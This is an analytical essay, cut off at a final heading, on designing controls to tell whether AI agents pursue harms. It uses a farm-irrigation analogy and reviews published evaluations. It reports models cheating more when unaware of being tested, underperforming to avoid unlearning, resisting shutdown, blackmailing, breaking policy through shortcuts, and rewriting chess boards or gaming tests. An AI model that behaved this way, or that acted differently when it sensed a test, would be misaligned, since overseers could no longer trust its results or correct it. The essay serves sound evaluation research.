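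*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured how often models cheated on a task with a tempting way to cheat, with and without a line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, while Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a single task, and testers don't usually tell an agent so bluntly that it is being tested. Still, the difference between the two versions suggests that testers can't assume a block that worked on one model will work on its successor.

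Some evaluators have limited their conclusions because models can recognise that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. In AISI's tests, Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 never spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but AISI could not rule out that they behaved well because they recognised the evaluation.

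It is also hard to know why an agent responds to signs of a test. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a fragile agent, which has learned superficial patterns in evaluations, from a strategic one, which pursues different objectives in different settings. The two can behave identically throughout a test. If the farm agent avoids the well whenever a notice looks artificial, the farmer can't tell which kind it is, and would do better to remove the artificial notices.

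AISI has built a tool that simulates realistic working environments for this purpose. But just adding everyday detail may not do much. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) varied 12 features of 11 simulated workplaces and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models. Extra material unrelated to the task only modestly changed how often the Claude 4.5 models mentioned being in a test.

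### Building a setting that reveals motives

Kroiz and colleagues (2026) built more than 20 environments for practising how to investigate why a model does something bad. They found it easy to mistakenly build an environment whose flaws explained the behaviour, and they offer five principles for avoiding this.

A test of whether an agent pursues a harm should make the user's intent clear. In an environment that Kroiz and colleagues adapted from earlier work, DeepSeek R1 took an arithmetic test after reading a document that said any model scoring above 50% would not be deployed and would undergo "unlearning", a procedure that removes abilities. R1 could have answered nearly every question correctly, but it scored 50% or less in 60.5% of runs. In its written reasoning, R1 kept returning to a sentence about determining whether it could be deployed, and it concluded that the user wanted a low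 score, even though its behavior looked like self-preservation. After Kroiz and colleagues removed that sentence and rewrote the document, the rate of low scores fell to 4.2% for R1 and from 31.6% to zero for OpenAI's o3.

They conclude that confusion about the user's intent fully explains the low scores. R1's reasoning supports this, but the rewrite also made the document longer and moved the consequences of a high score into a changelog at the end. A model that wanted to be deployed might have overlooked them there or taken them less seriously. The experiment therefore changed both how clear the request was and how noticeable the threat was.

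Kroiz and colleagues also cite a Palisade Research experiment in which models that had seemed to resist shutdown stopped doing so once their instructions gave shutdown priority over the task. They take this as a sign that the original instructions were ambiguous, and they may well be right. But a model that wanted to keep running might still obey an explicit rule, so its obedience doesn't rule out that motive. The farmer would have the same difficulty if the agent stopped using the well when told to keep the wetland wet.

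The environment should also avoid implicit nudges. Kroiz and colleagues suggest asking whether it gives the model both a bad action and a justification for it. In one of their better environments, a model drafting an email to investors comes across files showing that the company has concealed that its product is used for surveillance. The files contain no suggestion about what to do. In the farm example, a fault message would fail this check if it recommended the well and added that the wetland had no agricultural value.

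Realism matters because a model may treat an implausible setting as a game. In the number-guessing task, the program's code reveals where the answer is stored. No good test would do that by accident, so a model that opens the file may think it has found part of the puzzle. The farm has a similar weakness, since giving the well and the reservoir exactly the same price is convenient for the tester but looks contrived. The prices could instead vary from day to day, with neither source cheaper on average.

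The other two principles are that the behaviour should have uncertain causes and be surprising given what people know about the model's training. These are mainly for investigators who want practice, and a farmer with a dry wetland has no reason to prefer a difficult case. Uncertain causes do matter when building a test from scratch, because investigators can use a block to tell motives apart only if more than one could have produced the first harm.

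### Controls for the farm

The farmer can start by presenting the block as an ordinary fault. *AgentRx* (2026), a scheme for diagnosing why agents fail, separates signs of a restriction, such as a required login or a notice forbidding automation, from signs of a breakdown, such as a timeout or an unreachable service. The farm's message should contain only signs of a breakdown, for example that the river pump isn't responding and a spare part will take three weeks, which gives the agent a reason not to wait. If the agent then avoids the well, it is probably not obeying a rule it inferred from the lock. The message also gives the agent less reason to suspect a test, as long as it finds nothing that contradicts the story. If it opens the control panel and finds a lock command, it will suspect a test even more than it would have without the story.

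A harm-only block also needs an everyday explanation. For example, the neighbour might own a pump that tops up the wetland whenever the farm draws from the river. The agent would read about this in a routine bulletin.

Varying the wording of the message rules out a reaction to one particular phrase. The message could blame the same pump's failure on a burnt-out motor, a tripped breaker or a failed controller, each with the same repair time. If the agent goes to the well after one of these messages and to the reservoir after another, a wish to dry the wetland can't fully explain its choices. Small details occasionally matter. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the label a model had to put around its reasoning usually made almost no difference, but one label familiar from published alignment tests had a small effect on the most capable group of models.

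The farmer also needs a block that is just as noticeable but has nothing to do with the harm. In some runs, the bulletin could announce that the neighbour is topping up a fishpond instead of the wetland, with the notice in the same place and at the same length. This shows whether the agent changes its water source after any news about the neighbour. The equivalent for a fault in the river pump is a fault in the cold store, which shows whether breakdowns in general make the agent behave oddly.

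The two notices need to be equally prominent because models may respond more to what stands out than to what works. In the study by Järviniemi and colleagues, it made little difference whether a forbidden action would achieve its purpose, while a conflict between the model's goals and those of the people around it had one of the largest effects. They read this as some evidence that consequences don't strongly drive such behaviour. But they had often spelled out the conflict over several paragraphs and mentioned effectiveness more subtly, so the two cues also differed in prominence.

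Finally, in one condition the farmer gives the agent an explicit rule to keep the wetland wet. An agent that still dries it must have known that someone minded. The table shows what several agents would do when the river pump works and its water is cheapest. "Obeys rules" means that the agent won't break an explicit rule to get a dry wetland.

| Agent | Neighbour tops up the wetland | Same, with an explicit rule to keep it wet | Neighbour tops up the fishpond instead |
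|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | River | River | River |
| Pursues the harm, obeys rules | Well | River | River |
| Pursues the harm, ignores rules | Well | Well | River |
| Thinks the farmer wants the wetland dry | Well | River | River |
| Changes source after any news | Well or reservoir | Well or reservoir | Well or reservoir |

The agent that obeys rules and the one that has misunderstood the farmer behave alike in every column. To tell them apart, the farmer can state the intention without giving a rule, by mentioning that a dry wetland would be of no use to the farm. The agent that had misunderstood then has no reason to use the well, while the agent with its own reason to use it still does. Because this remark draws attention to the wetland, other runs need a matching remark about the fishpond. None of these conditions exposes an agent that pursues the harm but is convinced it is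 in a test, because it may keep using the river throughout, as an indifferent agent would.

The farmer can combine the conditions at random, as Järviniemi and colleagues did with their 12 features, and estimate each one's effect separately. The researchers compare odds instead of percentages. Rises from 1% to 5% and from 50% to 54% are both four percentage points, but the first increases the odds more than fivefold and the second by less than a fifth. If the agent used the well in half of the runs without the rule and a fifth of those with it, the odds would fall from 1:1 to 1:4.

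They also warn against rewriting an environment until the behaviour appears and then drawing conclusions from the version that worked. Suppose the farmer tries 20 fault messages, keeps the one after which the agent used the well most often, and then repeats the test with nets over the crop. The agent would probably use the well less even if the birds had nothing to do with it, because the high rate that got that message chosen was partly luck. To guard against this, the farmer should try new messages on randomly chosen combinations of conditions, with and without the nets, and then collect fresh runs for the comparison.

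## Counting the alternative routes and weighing the result

Even after the farmer controls for how the agent interprets the block, a move from the river pump to the well proves little unless the base rate of harm is low. To estimate that rate, the farmer must first decide what counts as the same harm and what counts as another route to it.

### Deciding what counts as the same harm

Suppose the farmer describes the harm as "some ecological damage". The well dries the wetland, but the reservoir's intake also kills a few fish and tanker deliveries burn diesel, so any route the agent takes after the farmer locks the river pump will count as rerouting to the harm. If the farmer instead describes the harm as "this wetland, dried by this pump", nothing the agent did after that pump was locked would count as rerouting, even if it drained the wetland by digging a ditch through it.

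The description "the water in the wetland falls below this mark" avoids both problems, but how wide the description should be depends on what the farmer suspects. If the agent may be trying to hurt the neighbour, flooding the neighbour's barn should count too. If it may be trying to get rid of the birds, poisoning them should count, even though the wetland stays wet. Each description corresponds to a different hypothesis and has its own base rate. The farmer can test several, but must not count reroutings under a wide description and then use the base rate for a narrow one.

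The farmer also has to choose which kind of damage counts as "the harm" before the test. Suppose an indifferent agent has a 10% chance of causing each of five kinds of damage, independently. If the farmer waits to see what occurs and then calls that "the harm", the chance of finding at least one kind is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, criticise a study of models playing chess on similar grounds. The study reported that models "hacked" games against a strong chess program, but it counted unexpected moves as hacks. Those moves might have been meant to confuse the program, or they might just have been bad moves. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 8%. Summerfield and colleagues accept the study's conclusion for o3 because its rate was so high.

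It is safer to count routes by what happens after the agent acts, and to write the list down with the description of the harm. Typing a start command and pressing a start button are different actions, but they run the same pump and drain the wetland in the same way. If the farmer counts them as two routes, an agent that presses the button after its command fails will seem to have rerouted. A route that nobody listed still counts if it leads to the harm as described, but the farmer has to estimate its base rate afterwards.

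### Leaving both kinds of route open

If blocking a route left only the reservoir to irrigate from, an agent that wanted the wetland dry could not show it while irrigating. Even an agent indifferent to the wetland would dry it if only the well were left.

Summerfield and colleagues raise this problem about a well-known experiment in which models blackmailed a fictional employee to protect a goal. The experimenters acknowledged in their supplementary material that the story ruled out other ways of meeting the goal. Such a result shows that a model can blackmail someone, but it provides much less evidence about whether the model would do so if it had a harmless alternative.

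An alternative route should not count as open if the agent doesn't know about it. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) let Anthropic's models explore four virtual rooms, each containing messages on a different theme. To make sure the model knew its options, they began every session with a tour in which it previewed the messages in each room and wrote a short description that it could consult afterwards. They also shuffled which theme went in which room, so that a preference for room 2 itself would not be mistaken for a preference for its contents. A farm agent could likewise start with a tour of every water source, with the names and menu positions shuffled between runs.

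### The likelihood ratio

Let *c* be the chance that an agent pursuing the harm finds and takes another harmful route after the block, and let *q*, the base rate of harm, be the chance that an indifferent agent takes one. If the agent reroutes, the *likelihood ratio* *c*/*q* measures how strongly the rerouting favours pursuit over indifference.

The ratio comes from Bayes' rule, which goal-recognition research also uses. *Goal recognition* is the problem of working out from someone's actions what they are trying to achieve. In *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020), the probability of a goal after some observations is proportional to its earlier probability multiplied by the probability of those observations given the goal. For two hypotheses, this becomes

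odds of pursuit after the test = odds before the test × *c*/*q*.

Suppose *c* is 0.9, and four equally attractive sources remain after the lock, three of them fed by the river. An indifferent agent then has a 75% chance of drying the wetland, so *q* is 0.75, and rerouting multiplies the odds that the agent is pursuing the harm by only 1.2. If one source in ten draws on the river, *q* is 0.1 and the ratio is 9. The table applies these ratios to the farmer's prior probability of 1% that the agent is pursuing the harm, or odds of 1 to 99.

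| Result | Likelihood ratio | Probability of pursuit afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reroutes once, *q* = 0.75 | 1.2 | 1.2% |
| Reroutes once, *q* = 0.1 | 9 | 8.3% |
| Reroutes after each of two independent blocks, *q* = 0.1 | 81 | 45% |

Even the last result leaves indifference slightly more likely than pursuit, because pursuit was so improbable at the start. These percentages also assume that the agent either pursues the harm or is indifferent to it. An agent that mistakenly thinks the farmer wants the wetland dry would also choose the well about 90% of the time. Rerouting raises the odds of that explanation just as much, so other controls are needed to separate it from pursuit.

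If the agent doesn't reroute, the odds of pursuit are multiplied by (1 − *c*)/(1 − *q*). With *c* at 0.9 and *q* at 0.1, this divides the odds by nine. If the harmful route is so hard to find that *c* is only 0.3, and *q* is still 0.1, rerouting would triple the odds, while a failure to reroute would reduce them by less than a quarter.

The farmer can roughly estimate *c* by telling a copy of the agent to dry the wetland in a simulation and counting how often it finds the well. This measures the agent's ability, which Summerfield and colleagues distinguish from *propensity*, a tendency to do something without being told to. An agent with its own reason to dry the wetland may try less hard than one under orders. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) cites a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched the donations they recommended and the requests they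 refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. A model that ranks a dry wetland highly might therefore do little to bring one about.

If exactly one of *N* equally easy routes is harmful and an indifferent agent picks at random, *q* is 1/*N* and the ratio is *cN*. With *c* at 0.9, a single block needs 23 open routes to reach a ratio of 20. With two independent blocks, five open routes after each are enough, because (0.9 × 5)² is 20.25. Building two blocks with five routes each is usually easier than finding 23 plausible ways to water a field. This arithmetic assumes that an indifferent agent chooses at random and that the blocks are independent, and both assumptions are doubtful for AI agents.

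### Why equally good routes aren't equally likely

In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested how language models choose between tools that do the same job. They assembled ten groups of five interchangeable online services, for tasks such as translation and weather forecasting, and wrote 100 requests for each group. They gave each request to a model five times, rotating the list so that every service appeared first once. An unbiased model would use each service 20% of the time.

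None of the seven models came close to spreading its choices evenly across services. In some groups, such as the one for looking up map coordinates, every model shown in the plot concentrated heavily on one service. Blankenstein and colleagues measured the share of choices that would have to move to other services to make the distribution even. For GPT-4.1 mini, this share averaged 0.33 across the groups. At that average, if all the excess in a group fell on one service, the model would choose that service 53% of the time.

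Suppose a farm agent with that bias has five sources open and favours the well. Then *q* is 0.53 instead of 0.2, and the likelihood ratio falls from 4.5 to 1.7. If the agent usually neglects the well, *q* is below 0.2 and rerouting is stronger evidence than a ratio of 4.5 indicates. The farmer can't tell which case applies by counting the sources.

Blankenstein and colleagues found that the best predictor of a model's choice was how closely a service's description matched the request, and that small changes to descriptions could shift choices considerably. Models also favoured services near the top of the list. Shuffling the list corrects for this order effect, but not for any preference for a particular name or description. The models in this study are now old, and the larger models were less biased than the smaller ones.

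Choices between kinds of work may be moving the other way. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) found that when 20 models had to choose between tasks and then do them, the more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. Many models shared preferences, such as favoring technical occupations over real estate. An agent might therefore prefer the well because running it involves more programming.

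A useless object can also attract an agent. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move through small grids to a goal square. In one grid, two paths were equally short, and one passed over a key that opened nothing. The agent collected the key in 67.3% of runs. In another grid with a useless key, it collected the key in only 17% of runs, but 75% of its inefficient moves were towards the key. The agent had performed just as well when Arghal and colleagues rotated or reflected other grids, so it could be free of layout bias and still be biased towards keys. The key may have attracted the agent because keys usually matter in training data.

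These biases also mean that an agent's choices after successive blocks aren't independent. Suppose that 10% of indifferent agents always pick anything called a well and the other 90% never do. The base rate for one block is 0.1, as before. The farmer locks the river pump, sees the agent use the north well, then locks that too and sees it use the south well. An indifferent agent that chose the first well was certain to choose the second, so the chance that an indifferent agent does both is still 0.1 instead of 0.01. The ratio for the two blocks is 0.81/0.1, or 8.1. The second block adds no evidence of pursuit, and the ratio is slightly lower than the 9 for one block because a pursuing agent sometimes misses a route.

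Repeating the same block a hundred times has a similar limit. If the agent uses the well every time, the farmer has measured one tendency precisely, but can't multiply the ratio by nine for every run. Testing a different model may not be an independent check either, since Blankenstein and colleagues found that most of their models favoured the same services. A second block adds more evidence if the harmful route it leaves open has a different name, a different position in the menu and a different kind of action.

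### Swapping the harm for a harmless effect

The farmer can measure *q* instead of calculating it from a count of sources. In a *swapped-effect control*, the tester replaces the harm with a harmless effect that the same actions cause in the same way. The farmer could run the agent on a copy of the farm where the river and the well drain a disused gravel pit instead of a wetland. Nobody minds whether the pit is wet or dry, and nothing that lives there eats the crop. The prices, names, menu and fault message stay the same. The share of runs in which the agent turns to the well is an estimate of *q* that includes any bias the agent has for or against wells.

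If the agent chooses the well in 61 of 100 runs with the wetland and 58 of 100 with the pit, the wetland seems to make little difference. If the counts are 61 and 12, something about the wetland is probably drawing the agent to the well. The same comparison would help interpret the useless-key result. Arghal and colleagues built a matching grid without a key, and the 67.3% is best compared with how often the agent took the same path there, since it might prefer one of two equally short paths for reasons unrelated to the key.

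Summerfield and colleagues recommend something similar for studies in which a model's instructions conflict. A model told both to finish its work and to shut down may waver, and researchers may report that it resists shutdown. They propose testing whether a model wavers as much when it is told to recommend one dessert but also told that another is better. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* applies the idea to motivation. A model does the same writing task when success would bring about an outcome it ranks high and when it would bring about one it ranks low, and judges rate the work without knowing which outcome was at stake.

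Epidemiologists call such comparisons *negative controls*. A guidance paper, *Negative controls and how to use them*, requires that a control have no causal link to the variable of interest and be open to the same biases. It also advises researchers to write down in advance the biases they expect and their direction. On the farm, the gravel pit must not matter to the harvest or to anything else the agent might want, but every incidental reason for choosing the well must remain. The second condition is harder to meet because a description that mentions a wetland shares words with different parts of the menu than one that mentions a gravel pit, and Blankenstein and colleagues' results suggest that this alone could shift the agent's choices.

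A control can also mislead by showing no difference. *Negative controls*, an article on the drawbacks of such controls, warns that two opposing biases can cancel out. Suppose a farm agent wants the birds gone, but its training has also made it cautious about anything labelled a wetland. It might then use the well equally often on both farms. The farmer could check for this by adding a second control, in which the well drains a wetland without birds. If only the caution affects the agent's choice there, it should use the well less often than it does with the gravel pit.

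The number of control runs limits how strong the conclusion can be. If the agent never chooses the well in 20 runs with the pit, *q* could still be as high as 0.14, because an agent with that base rate would do the same about one time in twenty. With *c* at 0.9, the farmer can defend a ratio of only about 6. To show that *q* is below 0.01, the farmer would need about 300 runs without the agent choosing the well.

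### Paying extra to reach the harm

The farmer can also lower *q* by making the harmful route harder than the harmless one. An indifferent agent then has a reason to avoid the harmful route, so an agent that takes it anyway either made a mistake or wanted something that the easier route didn't provide.

*AGENT* (2021), a set of tests of psychological reasoning for AI models, builds on a finding that infants infer which object someone prefers from how much effort the person makes to reach it. A similar method can measure how strongly an animal avoids a harm. A review, *Exploring rodent prosociality*, describes an experiment in which rats chose between two levers that delivered food, one of which also gave a neighbouring rat an electric shock. The rats used the harmful lever less once it caused shocks, but this aversion weakened when that lever delivered three pellets and the harmless one delivered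 one. By varying the number of pellets, the experimenters could estimate how much the other rat's pain mattered to the first.

Goal-recognition researchers have turned this into formulas. *Investigating the Combination of Planning-Based and Data-Driven Methods for Goal Recognition* (2023) describes Ramírez and Geffner's method, which compares, for each possible goal, the cost of the best plan that includes the observed actions with the cost of the best plan that doesn't. Suppose the river pump is out of use. Well water costs 18, and drawing it also dries the wetland. Reservoir water costs 14, and digging a ditch to drain the wetland costs 5. If the agent wants only to irrigate, using the well costs 4 more than using the reservoir. If it wants both to irrigate and to dry the wetland, the alternative is reservoir water plus a ditch, for 19, so the well saves 1. Seeing the agent use the well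 therefore favours the second goal.

The comparison should be made separately for each goal. *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (2026) criticises an earlier method that picked whichever goal had the cheapest plan consistent with the observations. That method could choose a goal even though someone with that goal would have used a cheaper plan that the observations rule out. On the farm, it would not account for the reservoir, where an agent that only wanted water could have got it.

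To see how price affects the evidence, assume that agents choose noisily but make costly mistakes less often. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) describes a model of this kind, in which the probability of a plan falls exponentially with its cost. Suppose only the well and the reservoir are open and well water costs *d* more. With a noise setting of 0.5 per unit of cost, an indifferent agent chooses the well with probability

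*q* = 1/(1 + e^(0.5*d*)).

For an agent to which a dry wetland is worth 6, *d* − 6 replaces *d*, which gives *c*.

| Extra cost of the well | *c* | *q* | Ratio if it takes the well | Ratio if it takes the reservoir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.9 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 6.1 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 14.9 | 0.74 |

As the price rises, taking the well becomes stronger evidence of pursuit, but a pursuing agent takes it less often, so taking the reservoir becomes weaker evidence against pursuit. At equal prices, the test is better at ruling out pursuit than at detecting it. With these settings, the ratio approaches 20 and can't exceed it, because even an agent that values the harm at 6 will refuse a very high price. The farmer would learn most by running the test at several prices and seeing where the agent gives up.

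The farmer also has to know what the agent tries to avoid. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) studies how observers work out people's motives from their actions, and its model adds the physical effort an action requires to the discomfort it causes in a given relationship. If reservoir water is cheap but requires a manager's permission, an agent that avoids asking for permission might pay extra for the well even if it has no interest in the wetland. Similarly, in a maze with four rooms, 25% is a reasonable guess at the base rate for each room only if the rooms are equally easy to enter.

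An action whose only effect is the harm removes most of these doubts. Economists use one in the *money-burning game*, in which a player can pay to destroy another player's earnings. In the version in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), each token that players spent of their own destroyed five tokens of the bonus of someone who had done an earlier task. Destroying the whole 100-token bonus took 20 tokens, half of what the player had for this purpose. Players knew that burning brought nobody any money, so they couldn't have done it to earn more.

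*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) gave language models a similar choice. Each model learned that its partner had kept 50 points instead of sharing them, and could then either do nothing or pay 6 points to remove 30 from the partner. A model that pays is pursuing the partner's loss, though perhaps as a way to enforce fairness. But offering only these two options may suggest to the model that it is supposed to consider punishment. On the farm, a drainage valve that costs money to open and has no effect on irrigation would serve the same purpose. The farmer would again need a matching valve for the gravel pit, since some agents open valves just because they are there.

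### The intention quotient

The likelihood ratio treats each test as a choice between routes. Cano Córdoba and colleagues, in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, consider everything an agent could have done and measure how close its behaviour came to making the harm as likely as possible. They model the situation as a *Markov decision process*, which lists the possible states of the world, the actions available in each, and the probability of each next state after each action.

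For any state *s*, a computer can calculate three probabilities of eventually reaching the harm. *P*max is the highest that any available policy could give, *P*min is the lowest, and *P*agent is the probability under the agent's own policy. The *scope of agency* is

σ(*s*) = *P*max − *P*min,

and the *intention quotient* is

ρ(*s*) = (*P*agent − *P*min)/(*P*max − *P*min).

A quotient of 1 means no available policy would have made the harm more likely, and 0 means none would have made it less likely. The quotient for avoiding the harm is 1 − ρ.

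Suppose the farmer has locked the river pump and the agent chooses the well in 90% of runs and the reservoir in the rest. In a normal year, the well always dries out the wetland and the reservoir never does, so the scope is 1 and the quotient is 0.9. In a drought, the wetland has a 90% chance of drying out even if the agent uses the reservoir. Under the agent's policy, the wetland then dries out with probability 0.99. The quotient is still 0.9, but the scope is only 0.1. The agent had so little influence on the outcome that its choice is weak evidence of what it pursues. If only one kind of route is open and the agent isn't allowed to let the crops die, the scope is 0 and the quotient is undefined, which again shows the need for both harmful and harmless routes.

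For a sequence of states, Cano Córdoba and colleagues average the scope and the quotient, weighting each state's quotient by its scope so that states where the agent could do little count less. In their case study, if the average scope is at least 0.5, they report evidence of intentional behaviour when the average quotient is at least 0.75, and evidence of unintentional behaviour when it is 0.25 or less. They treat all other results as inconclusive.

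### A car and a pedestrian

The case study is a simulated accident in which a car on a slippery street hits a pedestrian hidden by a parked truck at a crossing. The model has about 120,000 states. To keep the comparison fair, Cano Córdoba and colleagues excluded policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres, since a car that never moves would avoid every accident.

On the original sequence of events, the quotient was 0.73 and the scope only 0.18. The car came close to making the collision as likely as it could, but on that road no driver could have changed the odds much. The researchers therefore generated similar sequences, varying how slippery the road was and where, how careful the pedestrian was, and whether the truck was there. They added the new sequences five at a time. With six sequences in all, the quotient was 0.78 and the scope 0.33. With 21, the quotient was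 0.84 and the scope 0.50, enough to report evidence of intent.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues then compared three drivers in the same way. Cano Córdoba's doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI*, explains what each was built to do.

| Driver | Sequences examined | Intention quotient | Scope of agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for the end of the street and hits the pedestrian if it gets the chance | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
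| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Drives cautiously | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 |

Like a blocked path, the extra sequences change the circumstances until different motives would lead to different behaviour. The three drivers were almost impossible to distinguish on the original road, but a single sequence with a large scope of agency could tell them apart.

The thesis also calls an agent *committed* to an outcome if, from some point on, its quotient stays high whenever the outcome is still possible but not yet nearly certain. A committed agent may give up once the outcome becomes too unlikely. It may also turn to something else once the outcome is almost guaranteed, which is the behaviour a guarantee test looks for.

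### Where the quotient can mislead

The driver that ignores the pedestrian is the closest of the three to an indifferent agent, and its quotient is 0.53, well above zero. The thesis suggests that recklessness and negligence will generally produce middling values like this one, but the value depends on what the careless action happens to be. If the river pump is locked and the well is slightly cheaper than the reservoir, an indifferent farm agent will always use the well, and its quotient will be 1. The quotient measures how much an agent's behaviour favours the harm, but it doesn't account for how much an indifferent agent's behaviour would favour it. A tester therefore needs to calculate the quotient for an indifferent agent too, or for the same agent with the gravel pit in place of the wetland.

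The quotient also doesn't reflect what the agent believes. In the thesis's example, a car reads 30 on speed-limit signs as 80, so it speeds only in slow zones and appears to do so on purpose. The thesis argues that the method is still useful because, for other road users, this car is equivalent to one that speeds deliberately. But the difference matters a lot for repairs, because a car that misreads signs needs a better camera, while one that speeds deliberately needs a different goal.

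This problem is more general with language models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that people can often infer an animal's beliefs from its actions, because they already know that it wants food, safety or a mate. They are often unsure about both the goals and the beliefs of a language model, so the same action fits many combinations of the two. The likelihood ratio has the same weakness, because *c* depends on whether a pursuing agent knows that the well draws on the same water as the wetland.

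The description of the harm can go wrong here too. The paper and the thesis both define a collision as the car and the pedestrian being within five metres of each other along the street *or* across it. On a street this narrow, a pedestrian 40 metres ahead could count as hit. The "or" is presumably a slip for "and", since otherwise many sequences would start with a collision and leave no scope for agency. Even with "and", a car that passes four metres from a pedestrian counts as hitting them, so the quotient measures a tendency to get close as much as a tendency to collide.

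The procedure also keeps adding sequences until it reaches a verdict or a set limit, which gives borderline cases repeated chances to cross a threshold. It uses only sequences that end in the harm, so the cautious driver's score comes from situations it might rarely get into. The thesis calls the thresholds reasonable but arbitrary and says the parties should ideally agree on them beforehand, with stricter ones for a criminal case than for a civil one. The scores matched what the drivers were built to do, but the thesis notes that a fuller check would compare them with people's judgements of intent.

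The main obstacle to using this method on agents built on language models is that it needs an accurate model of the environment and a policy that gives the agent's action in every state. Nobody can list every state of a desktop computer, let alone calculate the best and worst policies. A tester could estimate *P*agent from repeated runs, and roughly estimate the other two values by telling copies of the agent to cause the harm or to avoid it while still doing the task. If the copies are not very good at either, the estimated range will be too narrow, and the agent's own behaviour may fall outside it.

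## What experiments on AI agents have shown

No published experiment appears to have tested a finished AI agent by blocking a harmful route and leaving both harmful and harmless alternatives open. Several studies come close, but the most detailed one blocked the harmless route instead. Its results are therefore better evidence about why agents take forbidden shortcuts than about whether harm is their goal.

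### Closing the permitted route

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave AI agents seven routine jobs on a simulated work computer, such as resolving support tickets or getting a training job into a queue before a deadline. Each job had an official way to finish and a shortcut that policy normally forbade. In one job, a platform team was about to run out of cloud credits. The agent could scale down the team's services and request an extension, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. The prompt never mentioned the shortcut, so the agent had to find it in the documents and tools.

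The researchers studied *instrumental* behaviour, such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown, which helps with many different goals. Each job had eight variants, and ten models attempted every variant of every job three times, for a total of 1,680 runs, or 210 per variant. Programs scored the runs from the final state of the computer, without using the agent's own account, except in two cases that the researchers decided by hand.

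| Variant | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Baseline: policy forbids the shortcut, official route open | 4 |
| Baseline, with monitoring | 6 |
| Baseline, but the policy is vague | 14 |
| Baseline, but success is critical | 4 |
| Success is critical, in existential terms | 3 |
| Policy permits the shortcut | 17 |
| Policy permits the shortcut, but it doesn't help | 1 |
| Policy forbids the shortcut, official route blocked | 37 |

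Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report the counts for the baseline and the blocked route, and the other counts follow from the total and the differences they report. In total, the models took shortcuts in 86 runs (5.1%). Policy permitted 18 of these shortcuts, so at most 68 broke a rule, and it is debatable whether the 14 under a vague policy did. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro took 57 of the 86, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none. Three of the seven jobs accounted for 73.

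When the official route was open, agents finished 98.9% of jobs, nearly always by that route, so they rarely needed the shortcut. Blocking the official route raised the number of shortcuts from 4 to 37. Shortcut use also fell sharply, from 17 runs to 1 (7.6 percentage points), when policy permitted the shortcut but it no longer helped with the job. Telling the agent that success was critical made no difference. The agents therefore seem to have taken shortcuts mainly to get the job done.

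The records of the runs support this. Three AI models reviewed the actions and messages in all 86 cases, without seeing the agents' private reasoning. In 83 cases, their review supported the view that the agent was taking a shortcut to get its job done. In 74 of those 83, the agent had tried the official route first, and in 78 its messages connected the shortcut to the job. The other three cases look like scoring errors. Two of them came from the blocked variant, so 35 may be a better count for that variant than 37.

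In the farm example, the blocked variant is like locking the reservoir, forbidding the agent to use the well, and still asking it to water the crops. An agent that uses the well is willing to break a rule to get water, which the farmer would want to know, but it need not be trying to dry out the wetland. Similarly, an agent that takes another team's credits is using them to close the shortfall, and nothing suggests that it wanted that team to run short. The result is good evidence that agents use the shortcut as a means, but not that they pursue the resulting harm for its own sake.

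A small follow-up gives another reason to doubt that the agents pursue the harm. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues repeated the blocked variant with the two Gemini models on the three jobs where shortcuts were most common, and the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. When the agent could file an approved report that the work was blocked, and this counted as finishing the job, shortcuts fell to 4 of 18 runs and the other 14 ended with a report. An agent that wanted the other team to lose its credits would have had no reason to file a report instead. However, reminding the agents to report obstacles also reduced shortcuts to 4 of 18, so the option to finish with a report may not have caused the drop.

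### When no honest solution exists

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, wrote 20 small programming tasks, each with a specification and five tests. One test contradicted the specification, so no honest solution could follow the specification and pass all five. They told the agent to follow the specification, but also that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed.

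GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of its runs, a Qwen model in 69% and a DeepSeek model in 65%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated. GPT-5.6 had never chosen a shortcut in an earlier part of the study, which asked models what they would do in workplace dilemmas, so its answers predicted poorly how it would act once it had a task to finish. Threatening the agents with shutdown or telling them they had failed repeatedly had no clear effect on cheating. Raising the stakes also had no clear effect in *Instrumental Choices*.

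Ozer and Nti then added one sentence saying that the specification took priority if a test contradicted it. The seven models they tested with this sentence did not cheat in any of 280 runs. The sentence changed what counted as doing the task properly, so a failed test was no longer a reason to cheat. Cheating was no harder than before, so agents that valued it for itself could have continued.

A clearer instruction might be enough to stop an agent that used the well in 86% of runs, if the reservoir was closed and the original instructions seemed to demand watered crops no matter what. A farmer who saw that result might still reasonably be alarmed.

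### The condition nobody has run

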